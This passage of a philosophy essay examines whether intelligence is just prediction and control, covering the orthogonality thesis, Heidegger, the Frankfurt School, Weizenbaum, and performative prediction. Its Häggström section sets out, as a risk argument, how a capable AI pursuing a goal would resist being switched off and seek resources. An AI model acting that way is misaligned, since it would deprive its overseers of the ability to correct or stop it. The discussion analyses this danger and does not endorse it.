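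Hume's theory would support the thesis, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

Bostrom's definition makes it unsurprising that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good ends, so the orthogonality thesis is no evidence that intelligence consists only of prediction and control. The thesis is also a claim about what is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving from it to the much stronger claim that hostile AI is likely. What an AI will want depends on how people build and train it, and Bostrom expects that one could, with effort, build a machine that valued human welfare.

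### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from AI as resting on two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. It seems to follow that AI could drive humanity to extinction, since nothing guarantees that its goals would be compatible with human survival.

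Müller and Cannon object that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. In the first premise it means general intelligence, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as far surpassing humans in virtually every field. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a superintelligence should be able to do this even better. In the second premise it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching given goals. The argument is therefore valid only if one sense works in both premises, and Müller and Cannon argue that neither does.

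They think the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful if both premises concern general intelligence. A person raised to value only paperclips could come to question that value. Defenders of the thesis would have to explain why a superintelligence couldn't do the same, why it wouldn't, or why doing so wouldn't affect its behaviour.

If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the system would be so dangerous. A chess program searches for good moves and has no information about anything beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to realise that it could also win by bribing its opponent or seizing the power supply. Müller and Cannon compare the program to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, whereas a general keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that an AI able to widen its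 view like the general should also be able to ask whether winning at chess matters, and they find it arbitrary to suppose that its insight would stop before that question.

The comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because a general who sacrifices a battle to win the war is still choosing means to victory. To show reflection on final goals, they would need an example of a general who decides that the war is unjust. Their doubt about chess programs was fair in 2021, when the clearest examples of superhuman AI played board games. Today's general-purpose agents work across many kinds of task, so it no longer seems far-fetched that an AI could look beyond one narrow setting.

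### Capable pursuit of a goal is enough

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. An AI that is good enough at achieving goals in the real world will infer that being switched off would stop it from achieving them and that more resources would help. If its goal conflicts with human survival, it is dangerous whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Bostrom had similarly defended his definition of intelligence as skill at reaching goals, on the grounds that this concept is the most relevant one for predicting what a system would do.

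This reply also explains why the AI might think about its power supply, which affects whether it wins at chess, but not about whether winning is worthwhile, which has no effect on whether it wins. Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could think about its final goal, but says that it would need a standard for comparing goals. A paperclip maximiser would judge goals by how many paperclips they lead to, and its present goal would nearly always lead to the most. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser devotes itself to preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy the maximiser and its paperclips if it refuses. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

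Müller and Cannon list thoughts that the standard argument seems to imply such a machine could not have, for example that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström argues that a superintelligence could certainly consider this thought but might not conclude that it is true. If "better" means "leads to more wins", the thought is false, and greater intelligence makes people less likely to believe false things. If "better" means "better for humans", the machine may agree that the thought is true and not care.

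Häggström admits that this assumes there is no objective "better" that would motivate any intelligent being. He thinks the argument for risk would fail if three disputed claims were all true: that there are objective moral facts, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any agent that learns them will act on them. Even then, humans would be safe only if those facts favoured their survival. He doubts the three claims but does not rule them out, so he concludes that they make the danger less likely but do not eliminate it.

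This is a strong answer to Müller and Cannon on the question of danger. Häggström also suggests that it makes sense to view "all intelligence as instrumental intelligence", because he can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. This suggestion has much less support, since nearly anything can serve some goal, and an ability that serves goals may also help in choosing them.

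He also suggests that people change their goals more readily than a paperclip maximiser would because they are confused about what they want. On this view, Ruth's uncertainty about her retirement is a lack of insight into a final goal she may already have. Wiggins would say that she has no such goal until she works out what a good retirement is, and that a planner who started with a precise goal would never have faced her problem.

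## Why did Horkheimer, Heidegger and Weizenbaum object to calculating reason?

Several twentieth-century thinkers complained that modern societies teach people to reason well about means and to stop reasoning about ends. They criticised offices, factories and sciences as well as minds, and many drew on the German sociologist Max Weber.

Weber called an action purposively rational if the person chooses it by weighing possible ends, means and side effects. He contrasted this with value-rational action, which people take out of conviction whatever the result, as when a pacifist goes to prison rather than fight. He thought purposive rationality was spreading through modern life, especially through bureaucracy, in which trained officials follow fixed rules, keep written records and answer to superiors. For example, when Ruth applies for her pension, an official checks her age and contributions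 and pays her the same as anyone else with that record. This is quicker and fairer than begging a local landowner for help, but it is not the official's job to ask whether the rules give people a good old age.

Weber feared that such systems would trap people in what a famous English translation calls an "iron cage". He held that science can work out what people would have to give up to reach a goal but not whether the goal is worth pursuing, so he did not expect reason to free them by finding better ends. Delanty and Harris explain in *Critical theory and the question of technology* (2021) that his account helped the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists, to see capitalism as an expression of something more pervasive, instrumental reason.

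### Horkheimer on the loss of objective reason

Max Horkheimer, who directed the group's institute, thought Weber's pessimism about reason was part of the problem. His *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) describes what he calls subjective reason as "the ability to calculate probabilities" and so to find suitable means to whatever end is given. This is almost the identity claim, but Horkheimer meant it as a description of what was left of reason after a long decline.

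Earlier philosophers, from Plato to the German idealists, believed in objective reason, the idea that the world itself has a rational order and that a life is reasonable if it fits that order. They saw calculation as a limited part of reason. In Horkheimer's account, thinkers first used reason to discredit myths. Later they applied the same criticism to ideas such as justice and equality, since no observation can confirm that justice is better than injustice. Eventually that claim came to seem as meaningless as "red is more beautiful than blue". People still pursue justice, but they can no longer say that reason supports it.

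Horkheimer thought that democracy is left defenceless if reason only fits means to ends. Suppose that a powerful group would profit from a dictatorship and has a real chance of setting one up. The only rational objection would then be that the plan might damage the group's own interests. Horkheimer had seen the danger himself, since the Gestapo seized his institute's building in 1933 and he spent the war in exile in America.

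A follower of Hume can answer that people may oppose a dictatorship because they care about its victims, and that this is reason enough. Horkheimer's argument also shows at most that it is dangerous to stop believing in objective reason. Weber could agree and still think the belief was an illusion.

Horkheimer also feared that people would come to accept all ideas without understanding them, much as mathematicians save effort by using symbols without thinking through every step behind them. He accepted that industry needs this kind of shortcut. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case of both the gain and the loss, because mathematicians can trust it even if nobody understands it as a whole. But Horkheimer also expected instrumental reason to lose its power to discover new kinds of content, like a razor blade that someone has sharpened too often. The same proof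 is evidence against this prediction if he meant it to cover mathematics.

### From mastering nature to mastering people

Horkheimer and the philosopher Theodor Adorno wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* during the war and published it in 1947. By "enlightenment" they mean the advance of thought in general, which has always aimed to free people from fear by making them masters of nature. They wanted to explain why it had led to catastrophe instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* sets out their reasoning together with that of *Eclipse of Reason*, and it runs roughly as follows:

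1. To control nature, people come to see it as material that has no meaning apart from its usefulness.
2. To use the material efficiently, they need steady and definite aims, so they also have to control their own impulses.
3. They organise other people for the same purposes, and so treat them as material too.
4. In the end even health and happiness matter only for what they contribute to the system, and nobody can say what all the control is for.

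Horkheimer and Adorno illustrate this with the story of Odysseus and the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Odysseus wants to hear the song and survive, so he plugs his rowers' ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. The ship gets past, but Odysseus can't act on what he hears, and the rowers hear nothing and keep rowing. He has defeated a force of nature by suppressing his own desire and using his men as machinery.

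The story illustrates the idea but is not evidence that history works this way. Ancient societies with very little control over nature kept slaves, and some technology reduces people's power over one another. Delanty and Harris give the example of the washing machine, a typical product of industrial capitalism that freed many women from tedious work. It is more plausible that mastery of nature only tends to lead to mastery of people, because methods for managing things efficiently can then be used to manage workers, patients or voters.

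### Habermas's objection

Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the Frankfurt School's next generation, argued that this critique undermines itself. If all reasoning is a tool of domination, then so is the reasoning in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and readers have no grounds for accepting it.

The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) argues that Horkheimer and Adorno never meant to condemn all reason. They say that their critique should prepare a "positive conception of enlightenment", free of blind domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds hints of an alternative in their work, including a way of thinking that uses concepts without letting them become fixed, and art, such as Picasso's *Guernica*, that shows people how barbarous their surroundings are. This evidence answers the charge that the critique rejects all reason, but the hints give little idea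 of how anyone should reason instead.

Habermas offered a more definite alternative, which he called communicative reason. Suppose a council wants to build a power station near a village. It could test which slogans make villagers vote yes, which would be instrumental control, with the villagers as the environment to be controlled. Or it could give its reasons, let the villagers challenge them, and change the plan if the villagers have better ones. In the second case the councillors claim that their facts are true, that the plan is right and that they are sincere, and anyone may dispute each claim. Habermas thinks people can reason about ends in this way without relying on Plato's rational order of the world.

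Someone who holds the identity claim might say that the councillors are still pursuing a goal, agreement, but tricking the villagers into agreeing would not achieve it. Judging whether the councillors have succeeded requires already knowing the difference between persuading people with good reasons and manipulating them, and prediction and control do not obviously supply that knowledge.

Habermas saw less need to criticise technology itself. He regarded it as more or less neutral as long as people used it only to control nature, and thought it became dangerous when politicians treated questions about how to live as technical problems. Delanty and Harris object that social media has made this division outdated, since much of the discussion Habermas valued now happens through technology.

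### Heidegger and the Rhine

Martin Heidegger had a related worry but very different politics, and joined the Nazi Party in the year Horkheimer lost his institute. His 1954 essay *The Question Concerning Technology* starts with the usual definition of technology as a human activity and a means to an end. He calls this correct, because it fits a jet aircraft as well as a sawmill, but adds that "the merely correct is not yet the true". For Heidegger, a statement is correct if it fits the thing it describes, but true only if it uncovers what that thing essentially is. Describing marriage as a way to lower a tax bill, for example, may be correct but misses the point of marriage.

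Heidegger argues that the usual definition of technology misses that it is a way of revealing, meaning a way in which things show up for people. In his example, four things are responsible for a silver chalice: the silver, its shape, the religious rite it is for, and the silversmith who considers how to bring these together. The silversmith helps the chalice appear rather than simply forcing a design onto metal. Modern technology reveals things differently, by demanding that nature supply energy that people can extract and store. Heidegger contrasts the peasant who once sowed a field and watched over its growth with modern agriculture, which he calls "the mechanized food industry".

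Heidegger's best-known example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joined the banks and left the river as it was. The plant instead makes the river part of the power station, as its supplier of water pressure. Heidegger considers the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, and answers that it is there only as something for tour groups to inspect, on the orders of the holiday industry.

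Heidegger calls things "standing-reserve" when people treat them only as stock, ready for use. An airliner waiting on a runway, for example, counts only as available transport. "Enframing" is his term for the way of revealing that leads people to see everything as standing-reserve. It is not a machine, and nobody decided to introduce it. People can become standing-reserve too, as in the phrase "human resources" or talk of a clinic's supply of patients. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but he now serves the demand for cellulose to make paper, which newspapers use to shape public opinion.

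Heidegger thought the greatest danger was that people would lose every way of seeing things except the calculating one, and wouldn't notice. By his reasoning, the definition of intelligence as prediction and control could be correct in the same limited way as the definition of technology as a means to an end. The definition of intelligence would describe how a mind looks to someone who already sees the world as something to calculate and order.

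### Could engineers build differently?

Heidegger's contrast between old and modern technology is too neat. He says that a windmill, unlike a coal mine, does not store energy, but medieval millers stored water behind dams. The American philosopher Andrew Feenberg objects more generally that Heidegger writes about the essence of technology as if technology could be built in only one way. Feenberg argues that every design reflects choices about whose interests count, and that people can choose differently.

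One of Feenberg's examples is Minitel, a small terminal that France's telephone company gave to households in the early 1980s so that they could look up information. The planners had treated users as consumers of information, but users soon turned Minitel into a way of sending messages to one another, and the system changed to suit them. Feenberg criticises Habermas on similar grounds, for treating technology as neutral and so overlooking the choices built into it.

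A follower of Heidegger could reply that a better design may still treat everything as a resource. Several dams on the Rhine now have passes that let salmon swim upstream, but their managers may just see salmon as another resource to manage. This is a fair point about attitudes, but if Heidegger's view gives no reason to prefer a river with salmon to one without, it is little help in deciding what to build.

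### Dreyfus and the background of common sense

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned Heidegger's earlier work into an argument against AI. *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) traces the argument to 1964, when Dreyfus spent a summer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He noticed that AI programs kept succeeding at simple problems and then producing disappointing results on harder ones. He thought this was because the programs "counted out" possible moves, while human experts see at once which few moves matter. Programmers tried to give computers the experts' rules of thumb, but part of expertise is knowing when to break them.

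Dreyfus's 1998 article *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language of the computer* uses the sentence "The box was in the pen" to illustrate how understanding language depends on common sense. If a child has been looking for a toy box, readers know that the pen is a playpen, since a box won't fit inside a writing pen. AI researchers hoped to write down all of this common sense. Following Heidegger, Dreyfus replied that it consists of skills and shared practices, and that turning it into a list of facts is "a task one cannot even begin".

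Later systems overturned several of Dreyfus's expectations. He accepted that computers could in principle play good chess, although he is most often said to have denied it. But he classed chess among the "uncomputable games", which a computer could not in practice handle by working through every possibility, and he saw no promising alternative. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Martin and Williams point out that it stored 700,000 grandmaster games and favoured moves that had worked in them. It could therefore use the experts' know-how without anyone having to state it as rules, an option Dreyfus had missed.

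He was also wrong about language. In 1998 he saw good reasons to doubt that the techniques of the time would ever let people talk to computers in ordinary language, and he suggested that everyone might have to learn to write cheques in a machine-readable script. Computers now read handwriting, and language models hold long conversations and correctly interpret the example of the box in the pen.

These successes support part of Dreyfus's argument. Nobody managed to write down common sense as a list of facts, and language models succeeded by learning from examples. But Dreyfus also endorsed Heidegger's claim that the relations that make up our shared world resist "any sort of mathematical functionalization". A language model is a mathematical function, and it captures enough of those relations to choose the right kind of pen. Seymour Papert of MIT saw this weakness early. In *The Artificial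 Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he replies that the analysis would matter only if computers had to follow the crude models Dreyfus attacked, and they do not.

Dreyfus also had a social worry that does not depend on what computers can do. He thought that bureaucracies increasingly ask experts to justify their decisions with explicit rules and separate factors, and that experts lose their expertise when they comply. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, but have to follow a checklist that conflicts with her judgment. However, asking experts for reasons is one of the few protections patients have against those who are confident and wrong. Dreyfus recognised the need to question experts, and suggested that they debate rival interpretations of a whole situation instead of defending each factor separately.

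### Weizenbaum on decisions that computers should not make

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program ELIZA in the 1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords. If a user typed a sentence with the word "everybody", it might ask "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Myths and Criticism of Artificial Intelligence*, he was shocked that some psychotherapists considered using such programs to treat patients.

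Weizenbaum (1976), in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, distinguishes deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his conclusion that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some right, but "ought not be given such tasks". He opposed what he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason". The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his example of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They thought a moral objection was not enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as an alternative.

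Weizenbaum (1976) argues in *A Response to John McCarthy* that a computer learns about the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence will always be alien in some human affairs. A judge knows from life what it is to be afraid or to depend on someone, and a computer does not, however well it reasons. John McCarthy had read Weizenbaum's book as saying that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people, but Weizenbaum points out that he had set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become.

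Weizenbaum also thought that machine therapy would harm patients even if it relieved their symptoms, because it would encourage them to see themselves as objects. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with it if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that a prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but does terrible harm. He was also concerned about responsibility, and had written in 1972 that if no human is responsible for a machine's output, nobody has any basis for challenging it.

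More accurate machines would not remove any of these objections, but some are stronger than others. Weizenbaum's claim about patients' self-image is a prediction that he offered as a belief, without data. Supporters of therapy apps say that many patients face long waits and that an app is better than nothing. The claim about alien intelligence has become less certain, since language models learn from what millions of people have written about fear and dependence, although learning from descriptions of fear is not the same as being afraid. The argument from responsibility has held up best. A court could answer it by letting a computer recommend sentences and holding a human judge responsible for them, but only if the judge really examines the recommendations.

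### Reading a language model as enframing

In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) applies Heidegger's ideas to current AI. Unlike Dreyfus, who often doubted that the engineering would work, Shakeri accepts that it does and asks what the machine is doing when it succeeds.

Shakeri's main example is attention, the step in which a transformer works out how much information to take from each word in a text. The network gives each word a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into weights:

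weight of word j = exp(score of j) / Σ exp(score of each word).

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three words into weights of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the second score rises to 2, the weights become about 47, 47 and 6 per cent, so the first word loses weight although its own score has not changed. Shakeri compares the scoring to the way modern technology makes demands on nature, because every word has to appear as more or less relevant on a numerical scale. Softmax then makes the words compete for a fixed total, which leaves no room for kinds of significance that cannot be compared.

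Shakeri's comparison of attention to enframing helps explain the mathematics but proves little about what the system can do. The attention weights control how the network mixes information, and they do not rank the things the words describe. The strengths of signals in a brain can also be compared, yet people can still find two choices impossible to compare. Shakeri offers the reading as an interpretation and does not claim that attention literally is enframing.

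The paper's more ambitious claim is that AI systems lack what Heidegger called care, meaning roughly that a person's own life matters to them. Shakeri argues that they therefore cannot question the goals they optimise. In Shakeri's view, a model can assign 60 per cent probability to one interpretation and 40 per cent to another, but it cannot recognise that a situation calls for commitment rather than probabilities. One could test this by seeing whether a model ever responds that a task is not worth doing, but a follower of Heidegger could reply that such a response is only another product of optimisation. The claim would then be about the process behind the behaviour, as in Block's argument about the lookup machine, and no behaviour could refute it.

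*AI Sprints* (2025) applies Horkheimer and Adorno's complaint that enlightenment replaces differences in quality with quantities more practically. It warns that research with language models may favour whatever researchers can quantify and formalise. For example, a historian who has a model sort 10,000 letters by emotion will get a tidy table, but it may not show that a letter is both bitter and loving. The historian can check for this by reading a sample of the letters.

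### Does the critique show what intelligence is?

Someone who accepts the identity claim can agree with much of this criticism. In *Relentless reason is our only weapon against the machines*, a recent defence of Adorno, Giannakakis says that medicine and engineering depend on optimisation, and that it becomes dangerous when it turns from a tool into a governing ideal. This objection concerns how people use calculation and how highly they value it. Even if a society uses its intelligence to build landmines, intelligence could still be prediction and control.

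Critics can reply that a definition affects how people treat one another. The Weizenbaum Institute gives the example of parcel delivery, where the prospect of robots has put pressure on workers to go faster, and they try to work like machines to avoid being replaced. If employers and schools think of intelligence as calculation, they may stop cultivating anything else. That would be a good reason to be careful with the definition, but it wouldn't show that the definition is false.

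To refute the claim that intelligence is prediction and control, critics need to identify something intelligent beings do that prediction and control do not include. Horkheimer's objective reason is a poor candidate, because he describes how people stopped believing in it without showing that they were wrong to stop. Habermas's communicative reason is a better candidate, because people do ask one another to justify their ends, and sometimes change those ends because the other side had the better argument.

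## What do critics and media theorists say that predictive machines do?

Many recent critics are more interested in what happens when banks, schools and governments treat intelligence as prediction and control than in whether that is what intelligence is. Their main claims are that predictions about people change what those people do, that this definition of intelligence grew out of managing and ranking workers, and that "intelligence" is the wrong word for what the machines produce.

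### Forecasts that change the outcome

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it concerns. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose that 10 per cent of a group of borrowers would default if the bank treated them as perfectly safe. The bank charges more when it expects more defaults, so if it forecasts a default risk of p, the actual rate is

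0.1 + 0.5p.

If a bank forecasts that 10 per cent of borrowers will default, 15 per cent will. If it then raises its forecast to 15 per cent, 17.5 per cent will default. If the bank keeps updating its forecast this way, it settles at 20 per cent, the only value that matches the outcome, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. The bank's records then show an accurate forecast, but half of the defaults happen only because of that forecast.

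Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, because the bank has no reason to change it after seeing the data that result from its use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey, also titled *Performative Prediction*, compares stable forecasts to echo chambers. A stable forecast may not have the lowest prediction loss. In this example, the expected squared error is 0.1 + 0.3p, which is 0.16 at the stable forecast but 0.10 if the bank forecasts no defaults. That forecast is wrong about a tenth of the borrowers, but the cheaper loans make the group as a whole easier to predict.

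A forecaster can therefore reduce its loss in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning (finding patterns in the world as it is) and steering (pushing the world towards a state that is easier to predict). Suppose the borrowers are more sensitive to interest, so that the actual default rate is 0.1 + 0.9p. The only stable forecast is now 100 per cent, at which everyone defaults and the prediction loss is zero. The loss measures only how predictable the borrowers are, so it does not reflect whether steering helps them, as it would have in the first case, or ruins them, as it does here.

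This is a serious problem for anyone who, like Gamez, measures intelligence by accurate prediction alone. A defender of the identity claim can reply that a bank with any skill at instrumental control would notice it was losing money and cut its rates. The reply works, but the borrowers' ruin then counts only as a cost to the bank.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can even be well calibrated and still have the highest possible loss. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 20 per cent of the people given a 20 per cent risk of default do default. Suppose that each forecast made an event exactly as likely as the forecast said. A forecast of 50 per cent would then be perfectly calibrated but would make the outcome as uncertain as possible, while a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent would leave no uncertainty.

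The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because an authoritative forecast changes the economy it describes. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954, as did Herbert Simon, who later worked on the General Problem Solver. They showed that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal. Their theorem defends social prediction against Morgenstern's objection, but the outcome that a forecast correctly predicts may still be bad for the people concerned.

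How much a forecast affects people's behavior depends on who makes it. A navigation service with millions of users can fill an empty road by reporting that it is empty, but one with a hundred users cannot. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a model in which a monopoly has the most power to steer people, while two firms with interchangeable services have none. The danger therefore comes from powerful forecasters rather than from prediction itself.

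An experiment published by Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts in 2008 shows how far a false popularity ranking can become true. They let 12,207 people listen to and download songs by unknown bands, and showed some of these people an inverted popularity ranking. Most songs gained or lost real popularity in line with the false ranking. But the best songs recovered in the long run, and people who saw the false ranking downloaded fewer songs overall. Participants saw a popularity count rather than a machine's forecast, but the same mechanism could operate when a website recommends whatever its software predicts people will like.

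Some forecasts are meant to help people prevent what they predict. Wisconsin's schools use a system that predicts which pupils will drop out, so that teachers can help them in time. Perdomo and other researchers evaluated it in 2023 with nearly a decade of data. To isolate the effect of a warning, they compared pupils with almost identical scores on either side of a cut-off. The system ranked pupils accurately by risk, but the schools' ability to act on its forecasts was limited. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the data could not rule out that it had no effect. The researchers also argued that the state could target help just as well by using information about schools and districts, without scoring individual pupils.

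Language models can also change what they predict, because people publish model-written text and developers then collect it as training data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends the idea of stability to models that learn from such text, and cites evidence that repeated training on it can make a model's output less varied.

### Does prediction close off the future?

Several theorists say more broadly that societies lose some of their possible futures when they rely on prediction. The sociologist Elena Esposito argues in *Artificial Communication* (2022) that algorithmic forecasts differ from traditional statistics because they concern individuals and help produce the future they describe. Insurers once predicted only how many drivers in a group would crash, but now they can score each driver. One danger is that some evidence never appears, such as whether an applicant rejected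 by a bank would have repaid the loan.

In *Cloud Ethics* (2020), the political geographer Louise Amoore describes how an algorithm reduces many possible interpretations to a single output that someone can act on. A border officer who sees a risk score of 0.8 does not see the other ways of reading the traveller's records, or how a small change in the system's settings would have altered the result.

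In *Discriminating Data* (2021), the media theorist Wendy Chun criticises how developers check their models. They usually hold back part of the past data and test whether the model can predict it. If a company has always promoted men, a model that favours men will pass this test, and its accuracy will look like a reason to trust it. Chun contrasts such models with climate models, which people consult to help prevent the future the models forecast.

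Sun-ha Hong, in *Prediction as Extraction of Discretion* (2023), argues that predictive systems change who has the power to decide. A social worker who must follow a risk score loses the freedom to make exceptions, while the managers who choose the system and its thresholds gain control over thousands of cases. This could happen even if the scores were no more accurate than the social worker's own judgment.

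*Do Androids Dream of AGI?* (Portella, 2026) quotes the media theorist Paula Cardoso's warning that algorithmic government will reduce "the field of the possible to the field of the probable". Portella expects models to do the same to culture by producing endless variations on what people have already made. This is plausible for routine writing but too strong as a general claim, since Claude was trained on old text and still helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

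In *Nonknowledge in Computation*, Marenko (2024) proposes resisting prediction by cultivating uncertainty. She starts from Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and treats this unpredictability as a resource for designers. The proof supports her proposal less than she suggests, because it only rules out a procedure that works for all programs. Engineers can easily show that a particular loan-scoring program will stop, and the uncertainty in its predictions comes from the borrowers' lives.

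Chun's example of climate models also counts against the idea that prediction always closes futures. A patient who learns that she is likely to have a stroke gains options if she can get treatment. Even when a model reshapes the world, the effect may not last. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo on the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, which "made itself true" as traders began to use it. But after the stock market crash of 1987, prices departed from the formula again. The paper concludes that institutions should keep examining what their predictions do, even once forecasts and outcomes agree.

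### The office, the factory and the intelligence test

Evgeny Morozov argues in the Boston Review that the founders of AI modelled intelligence on the office worker. The government agencies, companies and armed forces that led early AI research employed many clerks, who had little time and whose mistakes were expensive. Machines such as the General Problem Solver, which pursued a given goal under fixed rules, suited these employers. Simon had tried to build a science of public administration in the 1940s before he turned to a science of intelligence. In 1987 the computer scientist Terry Winograd compared the AI of his day with bureaucracy as Weber had described it. He said AI's techniques "are to the mind what bureaucracy is to human social interaction", since both work best without ambiguity, emotion or context.

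Morozov also thinks AI lost something when it took over ideas from cybernetics. Wiener and his colleagues compared thermostats with nervous systems partly to learn about nervous systems, and were willing to revise a model that did not fit. The founders of AI were mostly mathematicians and logicians, and in Morozov's account they came to define intelligence as whatever a digital computer could reproduce. They had no interest in boredom, for example, although a bored person stops pursuing a goal and may wonder whether it was worth pursuing.

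The evidence for this history is largely circumstantial. One AI researcher wrote in 1997 that if the field had served the military, it had "enjoyed a wildly indulgent master". Morozov asks why researchers with so much freedom produced so few radical alternatives. A simple answer is that they started with clear goals because it is easy to check whether a program has reached them. Morozov also accepts that today's language models, which learn from data and have no built-in purpose, resemble markets more than bureaucracies. His history therefore explains the General Problem Solver better than it explains ChatGPT.

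Pasquinelli (2023), in *The Automation of General Intelligence*, traces AI to the factory. He starts from Adam Smith's observation that people invent machines by imitating the way they have already divided up their work. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony divided up the work of calculating logarithmic tables by hand, using the method of differences, which continues a list of numbers by addition. For example, the gaps between the square numbers 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, each 2 larger than the last. The next square must be 16 + 7 + 2 = 25, and someone who can only add can continue the list for ever. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine, a forerunner of the computer, to do the adding.

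Babbage also saw that dividing work makes it cheaper. Suppose a ten-hour job includes one hour of difficult work, which costs £30 an hour, and nine hours of work that anyone can do for £10 an hour. Hiring one skilled worker for the whole job costs £300, while splitting it costs £120. Splitting the job also sorts the workers into grades of skill and pay.

In Pasquinelli's account, psychologists later extended this sorting to minds. Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a single factor, general intelligence. The statistical methods from such tests influenced Frank Rosenblatt, who designed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s. Pasquinelli concludes that machine learning automates measurements that people first developed to rate one another's abilities.

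Pasquinelli's case is strongest for early computing, because Babbage wrote that the division of labour suggests new machinery. The link with neural networks is looser. Kohlbry, reviewing *The Eye of the Master* in *Critical Inquiry*, points out that this part of the book emphasises conceptual resemblances, whereas a history from below might have shown how particular ways of dividing work became designs for AI. Gary Hall complains in *30-Second Book Review No.3* that Pasquinelli uses a nineteenth-century theory of labour to settle the politics of AI in advance. Pasquinelli has since broadened his account in *Vectors for Workers* (2025) to include workers' resistance and the pursuit of profit, and he says that no theory yet unites all these causes.

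Cave (2020) argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* that people have used the concept of intelligence mainly to justify power. Aristotle argued that those who lack reason are slaves by nature. European colonisers later used similar arguments to defend taking other people's land. Francis Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that mental ability is inherited. He later coined the term "eugenics" and wanted to discourage people he considered inferior from having children.

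Binet designed his test in 1905 to find children who needed special education, but American psychologists in the eugenics movement turned it into a way of ranking everyone. They tested 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War. Carl Brigham used the results in 1923 to rank what he regarded as races, and his work contributed to much stricter immigration laws. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless.

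Cave thinks that this history still shapes attitudes to AI. For example, four prominent scientists wrote in 2014 that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, but many people in the eighteenth century would have given more credit to hard work and thrift. He also suggests that affluent white men worry most loudly about superintelligence because a claim to superior intelligence has long justified their position. This may help explain who is afraid, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken, since Häggström's argument about a paperclip maximiser requires only a machine that is very good at reaching its goals.

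A defender of the identity claim can reply to all three histories that a definition's origins do not make it false. Galton also introduced the statistical concept of correlation while studying heredity, and medical researchers are not mistaken to use it today. Cave accepts much of this. He says that the history does not discredit all psychometrics, and he does not want people to abandon the word "intelligence". Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for heredity or race.

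The origins of a definition matter more when its main attraction is that it seems obvious. If people equate intelligence with reaching set goals because they grew up with exams and offices that reward this, their intuition is poor evidence that the two are the same. Defenders of the definition then need other evidence, such as the abilities that training on prediction and reward has produced. On Carnap's account, a definition is only better or worse for some purpose. Critics can therefore fairly ask whose purpose this one serves, since a definition that helps an employer compare clerks may be a bad guide for a school.

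### Is "intelligence" the wrong word?

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) describes the field's name as a marketing term from the beginning. John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label for their 1956 summer project that would appeal to funders and distinguish their work from Wiener's. The label now covers programs that fold proteins, play chess, match faces and hold conversations. Bender argues that these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, and that the shared name creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly.

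Chatbots strengthen the illusion because people understand a sentence by working out what its author meant, and so they imagine a mind behind fluent text. Weizenbaum saw this happen with ELIZA. Bender thinks that today's language models, like ELIZA, only manipulate the form of language, and she calls the result a "parlor trick".

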